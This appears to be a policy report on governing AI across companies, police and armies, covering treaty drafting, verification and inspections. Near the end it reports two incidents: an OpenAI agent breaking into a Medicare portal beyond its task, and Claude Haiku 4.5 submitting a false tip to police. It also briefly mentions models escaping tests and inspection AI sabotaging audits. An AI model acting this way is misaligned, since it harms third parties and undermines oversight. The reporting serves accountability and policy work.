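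Shared terms are also useful before any law exists. If OpenAI reports an agent's escape from a test as a security incident and Mistral records a similar escape as a software bug, a regulator cannot tell which company has the worse record. The Paris signatories plan to create a standard format and a common way to classify incidents, which would help if they carry out these plans.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord "is a start", and Amodei said much the same. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law. The Seoul frameworks, which became a legal duty in California, offer some precedent, and the state passed a law on standards for AI audits in the same month as the Accord, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

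Critics reply that a promise with no penalty for breaking it will fail when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Declaration lacks strong enforcement. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the Accord's auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

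David Sacks, a Trump adviser, answers that existing security laws punish negligent companies. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. The Accord might help such plaintiffs, because courts often treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But safety advocates object that these laws apply only after harm occurs, and damages would be of little use after a catastrophe that the company could not pay for.

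The Accord could also delay legislation. Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump wants AI firms to police themselves. Trump opposes new federal rules, and Congress is deadlocked. California is a large exception because most of the signatories develop models there, but Congress has already tried to override state AI laws. If Congress overrides those laws without passing a federal one, the Accord's auditors will report only to the companies that hired them.

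## Writing obligations for different kinds of holder

Companies, police forces and armies would each read a vague clause as it suited them, so an agreement binding them all needs firmer wording than the Accord or the Paris Declaration. Its drafters would have to settle its purpose and scope, define its terms, and list the acts it bans and the purposes it permits. They would also have to set duties for each role, limit exemptions, require national laws, and decide how members can change the text or leave.

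The most useful precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It covers armies, police and the chemical industry in a single text. Its drafters also had to deal with many substances that, like AI, are both useful and dangerous. For example, manufacturers put thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step.

### Purpose

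Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments must interpret a treaty in the light of its purpose, so a narrow purpose weakens every later clause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, aims only to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model that police used to track protesters would fall far short of that definition.

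A treaty is harder to negotiate when it has several purposes. One solution is a framework convention, in which states accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal to do this for AI, with the protocols and their deadlines listed at the outset. A framework convention would suit an agreement with many kinds of holder, since armies and electric utilities need different rules. But governments might ratify the framework and never finish the protocol on armies.

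Governments must also share the agreement's purpose. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on how each government ranks the outcomes. If both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, each mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back. If either would rather race while the other holds back, it will break its promise unless something deters it. Governments that fear losing control of AI have more reason to want mutual restraint, so an agreement is more likely to last if its stated purpose is to prevent a loss of control rather than to preserve a balance of power.

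### Scope

An agreement can define which models or activities it covers by the compute used to train a model, by the model's abilities in tests, or by what people use it for.

**Training compute.** Most proposals start with compute because regulators can measure it and trace the chips that supply it. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Scholefield and colleagues, proposals for international agreements set their lowest limits between 10^21 and 10^25. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, sets the lowest threshold in its blueprint for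 domestic law at 10^26 to cover only a handful of developers.

A compute limit applies to training, so it does not cover copying a model, and fine-tuning takes very little compute. Training requires roughly six operations per parameter used for each token the model reads. Fine-tuning a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on a billion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^20 operations, about one-thirtieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

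The book's draft treaty partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 operations for *post-training*, meaning any training after a model's initial training. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty also counts as post-training. The limit would restrain a developer like Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3 much more capable without changing its base model, but it would still allow the small fine-tuning run described above.

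The same draft requires anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^23 operations and four years to perform 10^24. The rule would also affect people who run models but don't train them. A utility that ran the full Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own H100s would have to declare them because the model needs about 40, but someone with a smaller model that needed no more than 16 would not.

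**Tested capability.** Tests measure something closer to what people fear, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon. But Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score a lot, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For instance, answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Righetti suggests a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. This would be more convincing than a quiz but take longer, and a developer could publish the weights before the trial ended.

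Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes paid testers who spent 3,000 hours testing one system's safeguards. None got past them in all ten cases, but when the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Copying makes this worse, because a test result applies only to the version tested, and a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no reason to submit the new version. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore have to remove the model's refusals, train it further in the dangerous skill, as a hostile user might, and test the result. Even this test can't cover training methods invented later.

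Rules on use still work after people copy a model, because they apply to what a holder does with any version. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that supporters of these rules want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models want to leave users free and put the burden on developers. It adds that rules on use can be just as burdensome, and often more so. Rules on use also come too late for some dangers, because a developer can lose control of a model during training, or a thief can steal its weights, before any customer has used it.

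| Scope set by | Where it works best | What it misses once people have copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs | Copying, small fine-tuning runs and cheaper training methods |
| Tested capability | Decisions to release a model or publish its weights | Modified versions that nobody submits for testing |
| Use | Companies, police and other organisations that keep records | Private use that nobody sees, and harm that occurs before use |

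An agreement that covers every holder needs to use compute to determine which training runs need approval, tests to determine which models a developer may publish, and rules on use to bind everyone who runs a copy.

### Definitions and banned acts

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended use as well as its ingredients. Article II covers all toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them, except those intended for a permitted purpose, provided that the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine that would be a weapon if it were loaded into an artillery shell.

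This definition covers poisons that nobody had heard of when diplomats wrote it. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any of the convention's lists. It was still a chemical weapon because the attackers intended it to harm people.

A ban that depended on intent alone would be easy to evade, since anyone can claim good intentions. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the test of types and quantities protects against this. A laboratory might plausibly hold five grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not five tonnes.

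The list of banned acts is also broad. A party may never develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. An AI agreement could similarly forbid people to develop, adapt, supply or use a system for a banned purpose, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. "Adapt" and "supply" would cover someone who fine-tuned Kimi for such an attack and passed it to the attacker. The ban would apply regardless of the model's name or how much compute it took to train.

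Broad definitions can cover trivial cases. American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door knob, causing a minor burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. An AI agreement could avoid this by applying its international duties only above a minimum level of harm and leaving lesser offences to ordinary law.

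A definition can also be too narrow. *The Frontier Act*, a US bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a *frontier developer's* work with a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If a utility's fine-tuned copy caused the same harm, that part of the definition would not apply, because the utility is not a frontier developer. Drafters should define the harm first and decide separately who must prevent it.

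The comparison fails on quantity, which is a poor guide to what someone intends to do with an AI model. The same copy of Kimi can schedule repairs and attack a rival's network. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the data a holder used for fine-tuning or the tools it connected to the model. A utility whose maintenance agent has software for breaking into other companies' computers is in a similar position to the laboratory with five tonnes of nerve agent, except that the utility could delete the software in seconds.

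A test of purpose also does little to prevent accidents. A developer that trains a model to design medicines has a peaceful purpose, even if the model escapes and does enormous damage. The book's draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual purpose.

Finally, the Chemical Weapons Convention required major powers to give up weapons that most of their generals could do without. Armies expect AI to be far more useful, and they also use it for payroll and translation. A complete ban on military AI would therefore be much harder to win than the ban on chemical weapons was.

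### Permitted purposes

The convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four purposes. Companies, hospitals and researchers may use them for peaceful work, and anyone may use them to develop protection, such as gas masks. Armies may use them when the military benefit does not come from poisoning people, so a poisonous rocket fuel is legal. The fourth purpose is law enforcement, including riot control, so police may use tear gas on a crowd, although armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

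The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement but does not define the term. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Because the term was undefined, Russia could argue that the rescue was law enforcement and its use of the gas was legal. The parties decided only in December 2021, over Russian opposition, that law enforcement does not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

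An AI agreement that simply permitted "law enforcement" would have the same weakness, since nearly everything police do counts as law enforcement. The agreement should also limit the methods police can use, for example by allowing them to rank suspects in a particular investigation but not to score everyone in a city.

Permission for defensive work needs limits too. A hospital should be able to use a model to attack its own network in search of weaknesses. The agreement could require written permission from the owner of every network the model attacks. An inspector can check for that document instead of relying on a claim to be doing "security research," which proves very little.

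### Duties by role

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was a weapon in the First World War. A plant must declare its production of a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, while the threshold for most Schedule 2 chemicals is one tonne.

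Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to a government office called a national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A chemical company therefore deals mainly with its own government, as *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority, explains. Small users have no reporting duties. This is a good pattern for AI, because a treaty that required every clinic with a chatbot to report abroad would produce millions of useless forms.

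A graded list of AI models would also have to cover models derived from them. If it named only Kimi K3.1 Pro, a holder could fine-tune the model, rename it and claim that the duties no longer applied. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents a similar evasion by listing whole families of nerve agents. An AI list could include "every model derived from these weights", but that would not cover a model distilled from Kimi's answers, so the list would also need a capability test.

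Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that divides duties among governments, auditors and cloud companies. Government AI security institutes would set a compute threshold and periodically test models above it during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much compute they use.

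The proposal depends heavily on institutes trusting one another. An institute may be able to examine only its own country's models closely, so the United States might have to accept a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

The conditional treaty also imposes no duties on a bank or police force that only uses a finished model, so an agreement for all holders would have to add such duties. Developers could test models and warn users about faults, hosts could stop distributing versions with known dangers, and deployers could limit what their systems do and report accidents. Private individuals could have only the duty to refrain from the banned acts, because nobody could enforce a requirement to keep logs on millions of home computers.

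### Exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban applies to national security agencies too, but the convention states which military purposes are legal and protects secrets that inspectors might see. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI instead exclude defence and national security from their rules. A government can have good reasons to hide how its army uses AI, but these justify limiting what it must disclose, not exempting it from every duty.

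Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models if possible. They also oppose exempting an international laboratory, though several other proposals would let one train models that are forbidden to everyone else. Such a laboratory could share the benefits of AI more widely, but its models could be as dangerous as any company's.

The book's draft treaty would allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles if its director-general considered the activity safe and two-thirds of its 15-member council agreed. Requiring a vote for each exception is much safer than exempting a whole field in advance. But a medical exception could be misused if it covered all of a hospital company's training runs. The exception should name the specific run, its size and the finished model's intended use, and lapse if any of these changes.

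### National implementation

According to the OPCW's guidance on national implementation, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the banned acts crimes under its own law and to tell the OPCW what laws it has passed.

Putting a treaty into national law can take years. India's parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, but most of it came into force only on 1 July 2005, eight years after the convention did. The act, reproduced in the legal database Indian Kanoon, also applies to Indian citizens abroad and to Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries. An AI law would need the same reach, or a developer could send an employee to another country to publish a model's weights. The agreement could also set a deadline for passing national laws and suspend a late party's vote until it passed them.

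Some critics think national implementation would put democracies at a disadvantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China's government favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The institute expects that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. It adds that China is behind and would benefit from slowing the leader down. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a government can sign a ban and break it. But the claim about China's intentions is speculative, and the argument applies mainly to treaties that leave checking to each government.

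Two proposals would rely less on trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independent auditors can examine. Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run large enough to need monitoring before it could begin. This could work for a few large data centres, but the two countries could not station inspectors at every utility and police station that runs a model. For these holders, even a strict international agreement would depend mostly on domestic regulators and courts.

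### Amendment

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The delay did little harm because the convention's general ban already covered the poison. An AI agreement that relied on a numerical limit would lack that protection. If downloadable models continued to trail the frontier by three to seven months, a 27-month delay would be at least three times as long as they needed to reach today's frontier.

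Compute limits also weaken as developers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in two years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 9 × 10^24. That is more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, yet the 10^24 run would be legal under a limit meant to forbid a model that capable. Some researchers therefore want to review limits every couple of months.

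Whoever can change the limits has great power over the parties. Scher and colleagues would give this power to an executive council that initially contains only the United States and China. Its members could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement. Two governments can decide quickly when they agree, but either could keep an outdated limit in place. The book's draft treaty would create a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it.

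The second arrangement is faster, but states are less likely to accept it because a majority could ban a training run that China or the United States considered vital. A compromise is to require every party's consent to change which acts are banned, but only a majority to change numbers within a range fixed in the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already makes it easier to make technical changes to its lists than to change its main articles.

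Drafters could also introduce obligations in stages, as Scher and colleagues do in their plan for moving from the present to their full agreement. It makes sense to register chips before limiting training, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing where the chips are. The book's draft treaty advises against smaller first steps on the ground that the danger is already clear, and gives parties 120 days to gather large groups of chips into declared facilities. A slow start gives developers time to train the models the agreement is supposed to prevent, but a government that has never counted its chips could easily miss a 120-day deadline.

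### Exit

Finke examined the exit rules of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified the conditions under which a treaty would have succeeded and could end. The rules mainly covered how a dissatisfied party could leave. Finke considers this inadequate for AI, because a halt means giving up large benefits and governments will want to know when it might end.

The paper compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Governments could wait for a period without serious accidents, although someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced enough, but governments might distrust the panel or disagree about which risks matter most.

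Finke recommends an initial five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing more powerful training. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party that wants to race would therefore have a reason to reject every proposal. A safer default would keep the limits in force until enough parties voted to relax them, but some governments would then refuse to join.

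Under Finke's plan, a party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. About 70% of the 86 treaties Finke cites require longer notice. The four months are based on the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, but a government could prepare in secret before giving notice, and if it already had the data centre, it could start training on the day it left.

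Open-weight models make exit riskier still, because a state that left could publish a dangerous model the next day, and rejoining later would not recover the copies. Some duties should therefore continue after a party leaves, especially the duty not to publish models it obtained through the agreement. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a party that gives notice to withdraw remains bound while it is fighting a war. A similar rule would be useful here, because an army would most want to be free of its commitments during a war.

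### One model, three holders

Suppose an electric utility, a police force and an army unit in France each download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The utility uses it to manage the grid, the police to analyse evidence and the army to plan supply convoys. Rules based on training compute or test scores would treat the three copies the same, so only rules on use can distinguish them.

**The utility.** A first attempt at its clause might be:

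> *An operator shall not let an AI system change the electricity supply beyond the regulator's limit.*

The utility could obey this and still cause a blackout. If the limit were two megawatts per change, its agents could make a hundred changes of one megawatt each. It could also have an employee approve whatever the model recommended and say that a person had made the change, or give the work to a contractor. A better version closes these gaps:

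> *An operator, and anyone acting for it, shall install separate equipment that keeps all changes an AI system makes or recommends within the regulator's limit for each hour.*

This clause has the advantage that the separate equipment will still enforce the limit if the utility fine-tunes or replaces Kimi. The remaining weakness is that a regulator that does not understand the grid could set the limit too high.

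**The police.** A clause that allowed police to use AI "for law enforcement" would allow almost anything. A narrower one might read:

> *Police shall use an AI system to identify or rank people only to investigate a specific offence, with written approval from outside the investigating team.*

Police could still describe the offence as "public disorder" and rank everyone who had attended a protest. They could ask Kimi to summarise 10,000 messages instead of ranking their senders, although a summary that mentions three people has picked out three suspects. Or they could ask an intelligence agency to run the search and send them the names. The clause therefore needs two more sentences:

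> *The approval shall name the people or records that police may search and shall expire after 30 days. The same rules apply to any result that singles out a person, including a result from another agency.*

Officers might still use the model without approval. The agreement could discourage this by requiring courts to exclude evidence that police obtained this way, but that would not help someone whom police watched and never charged.

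**The army.** The wording that governments would find easiest to accept is probably:

> *This agreement does not apply to activities that protect national security.*

This exemption could defeat the whole agreement. The army's convoys would be exempt at once. The police could claim the exemption for any investigation of terrorism, and a minister could declare that a reliable electricity supply is vital to national security. All three holders would then be free of their duties, although none had changed its model or how it used the model.

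Limiting the exemption to the armed forces would help less than it seems to. The French Gendarmerie, which polices much of the country outside the big cities, is a military force of about 100,000 people. An exemption for the armed forces could free it from rules that bind the police in Lyon. The army could also run Kimi on its own servers and let the police send it questions. The exemption should therefore depend on the task, whoever performs it:

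> *Armed forces shall obey the bans in this agreement. A party may keep the details of a military system secret from other parties if an independent national body with security clearance reviews the system each year. This exception does not cover policing or civilian services, whoever provides them.*

A government could still call its critics terrorists and describe surveillance of them as a military operation. The reviewing body must therefore be able to reject the government's description, which it is unlikely to do if the defence minister can dismiss its members. Each party could also publish the number of systems it keeps secret. A rise from 10 to 400 in a year would give other parties a reason to ask what the systems do.

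The United States or China might refuse to join an agreement with this clause. If so, negotiators could move the army's duties to a separate protocol and leave the rest of the agreement without a national security exemption. The army would have no duties until its government accepted the protocol, but the police and the utility could not avoid theirs by claiming a national security exemption.

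## Checking whether thousands of holders comply

A limit on how police rank suspects, or on how an electric utility's AI agents move power, does little good if no outsider can find out whether the organisation complies. *Verification* means that someone other than the holder checks whether the holder is keeping an obligation. It is easiest for a large training run, which needs a building full of chips, and hardest for a downloaded model that someone uses in private.

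Under the scheme proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors must confirm that a state uses its declared computing power as it claims, and that it has no undeclared computing power that it could use to break the rules. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses functions built into AI chips, two use external devices that monitor the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three could be ready soonest because they need no new technology.

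### What outsiders can observe

**Chip sales.** *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make the processors for all AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they left. Finding the millions of chips already sold would be harder, and inspectors would have to add new factories in China to the count. Sales records show only who bought a chip, and the buyer may have resold it or rented it out.

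**Data centres.** One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. But the 40 or so chips that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro draw only as much as 40 homes, which a factory or hospital could easily hide in its own power use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers groups of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable. Groups that small are still useful for research, and the paper cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

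Electricity use shows that chips are running, but not what they are doing. For declared chips, the owner could hand over a record of each job, and inspectors could repeat a small piece of it on their own machines to check that the results match. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' requests but could not easily train a large model together. Researchers are still working on both methods. Neither would reveal that a police force was using a finished model to rank protesters, because that job looks like any other request.

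Inspectors could ask cloud companies and model suppliers for their customer records, but no such records exist for a holder that runs a downloaded model on its own chips.

**Deployers' logs.** The main record is then the deployer's own logs, which the deployer can edit or delete. A regulator could make editing detectable by collecting a fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would keep the contents private, but it would not reveal a request that the deployer never logged.

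**Staff.** Employees can reveal what the logs don't record. Scher suggests copying a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation. A company could also have five or more employees from different departments sign a statement that the company is doing no banned work, so that several people would have to cooperate in a lie.

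| Evidence | What it can reveal | Whether it survives when a holder owns its machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought how many chips | Yes, except for resold chips and those sold before records began |
| Electricity use and satellite images | A large data centre | Yes for thousands of chips, no for a few dozen |
| Cloud records | Who rented chips, and how many | No |
| Model supplier's records | What customers asked the model | No |
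| Deployer's logs | What the system did | Only if the holder keeps them honestly |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed | Partly, because victims can still report harm but may not know the cause |
| Staff disclosures | Violations that colleagues know about | Yes in an organisation, no for a person working alone |

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Frontier developers are few enough for inspectors to work inside them full-time. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China use such inspectors to enforce a joint slowdown, and calls this Whole-Lab Inspection. Choussat and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

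The two governments would first agree on which work to restrict, such as using AI systems to design more capable ones without human direction. Each would then admit the other's inspectors to its frontier laboratories. A laboratory would let the inspectors read its internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not run or change anything. They could see about as much as the company's head of security. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, which means that much of the evidence already exists.

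The inspectors would begin with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were banned research. AI agents would search the remaining records and pass anything suspicious to a person. Meanwhile, inspectors at the offices and data centres would question employees and examine the hardware. If a developer had trained a finished model further, inspectors would compare its abilities before and after, and check which skills the training data was meant to improve. These checks would cover models like GLM-5.3, which a limit on large training runs could miss.

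To look for hidden projects, the governments would get production and sales records from the leading chip makers and compare them with the chips at declared sites. If a country's companies had bought 1.2 million chips and declared a million, inspectors would ask where the other 200,000 were. Satellite images and electricity data would help them search.

Most of this could start soon. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now. But the paper reports that the most demanding audits, which try to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

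Searching a laboratory's records is harder than Choussat and Khoja suggest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of its own records for cases where Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. Spending one minute on each, a person would need about 85 working years to review the flagged transcripts.

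Inspectors would therefore depend on AI to read the records, and would need to know that it did so honestly. Scher warns that the AI must resist manipulation and must not sabotage the inspection, and that inspectors would have to confirm that it examined everything it should. Anthropic also wanted to find the incidents, whereas a company hiding banned work could discuss it in person and run it on undeclared chips.

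### Ten thousand deployers and 200 inspections

Resident inspectors suit frontier training because it happens at few sites. If ten developers each needed 20 inspectors, the total would be 200. Placing only two in each of 10,000 companies and public agencies would take 20,000 inspectors, and most of them would be monitoring routine work such as sorting insurance claims. Regulators would have to visit a sample of these organizations instead.

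If 50 of the 10,000 deployers are breaking a rule and the regulator inspects 200 deployers at random each year, each violator has a 2% chance of being inspected that year. The chance that all 50 avoid inspection is about 0.98^50, or 36%, so the regulator has about a 64% chance of finding at least one violator. On average it finds one a year.

A 2% annual risk of inspection will deter few violators. A company that broke the rule for ten years would have an 82% chance of never being inspected. These figures assume that every inspection of a violator exposes the violation. If inspectors missed half the violations at the companies they inspected, the chance of finding at least one violator would fall to about 40%, and each violator's annual risk of being caught would fall to 1%.

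Random inspections are much better at measuring how common violations are. If the regulator made 200 and found no violations, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of deployers were breaking the rule. But with 10,000 deployers, about 150 could still be breaking it.

The regulator can catch more violators by choosing whom to inspect. Suppose it can identify 1,000 high-risk deployers, perhaps because they let AI agents act without human approval, and that these include 40 of the 50 violators. If it inspects 150 deployers in this group and 50 outside it, it will find about six violators a year instead of one. A violator has a 15% chance of being inspected each year in the high-risk group and about a 0.6% chance outside it, so a company that learned how the regulator defined the group would have a reason to stay out of it. If the regulator's criteria for high risk were no better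 than chance, it would still find about one violator a year, as it would with random selection.

Tips from staff help even more. If the regulator received 50 tips and ten were correct, following them all up would catch ten violators, and the remaining 150 random inspections would catch about 0.6 more. That is more than ten times what random inspection alone achieves, even though most of the tips were wrong. Random inspections are still necessary because some violators have loyal staff who won't report them, and a rival could use false tips to keep inspectors busy elsewhere.

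Employees at a bank or a police force can send such tips, but nobody is likely to report a person using a model alone at home. Scher suggests undercover operations, in which investigators pose as customers or partners in a banned project. Police already use these against people who sell drugs or weapons parts. Such operations would help against someone who sells AI-assisted cyberattacks, but not against someone who never deals with strangers.

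### Inspections in the chemical industry

The closest precedent for checking thousands of private sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires member countries to declare plants that handle certain chemicals. On a routine visit, inspectors from the OPCW, the convention's implementing body, compare a plant's declaration with its equipment and records and look for signs of undeclared production. The OPCW made 241 routine industry inspections in 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted them, when roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years.

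The OPCW visits plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals much more often, and chooses among the rest partly at random. Its overall inspection rate is nearly 5% a year, more than twice the rate in the example of the 10,000 deployers. At that rate, a regulator would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one of the 50 violators each year, but each violator's chance of being found would still be only 5%.

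Chemical inspectors announce routine visits at least 48 hours ahead at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals and at least 120 hours ahead at plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals. This notice does little harm, because a company cannot easily rebuild a reactor or remove every trace of a nerve agent in five days. But an AI deployer could delete a model and its logs in minutes, so AI inspectors would need to arrive unannounced or order the deployer to preserve its records before they came.

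The convention also allows *challenge inspections*. Any party that suspects another of a violation can demand an inspection of any site in that country, which has no right to refuse. No party has ever used this power, probably because a government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would embarrass itself and might reveal what its spies knew. The power may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how well it would work.

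Scher and colleagues copy the idea in their draft agreement. Once the executive council called for an inspection, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. That would stop a company from driving away with 10,000 chips, but anyone could still send a model over the internet. Challenge inspections are therefore a good way to find an undeclared data centre, but not an undeclared copy of a model.

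### Two incidents that developers reported late

Inspectors will miss most violations, so agreements also rely on holders to report their own. Two incidents in 2026 show how well self-reporting works when the holder is a frontier developer with detailed logs and specialist staff.

OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*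 (2026) gives the prime minister's date of 18 June, which is consistent with American time.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

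The other incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions had forbidden Claude to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

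| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer's discovery | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Notice to the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days from event to discovery | Up to 54 | 72 |
| Days from discovery to notice | At least 29 | 9 |
| Total days | 83 | 81 |

Neither agency knew what had happened until the developer told it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Both incidents might have stayed secret if the developer had not reported them, so its reports were valuable even though they were late.

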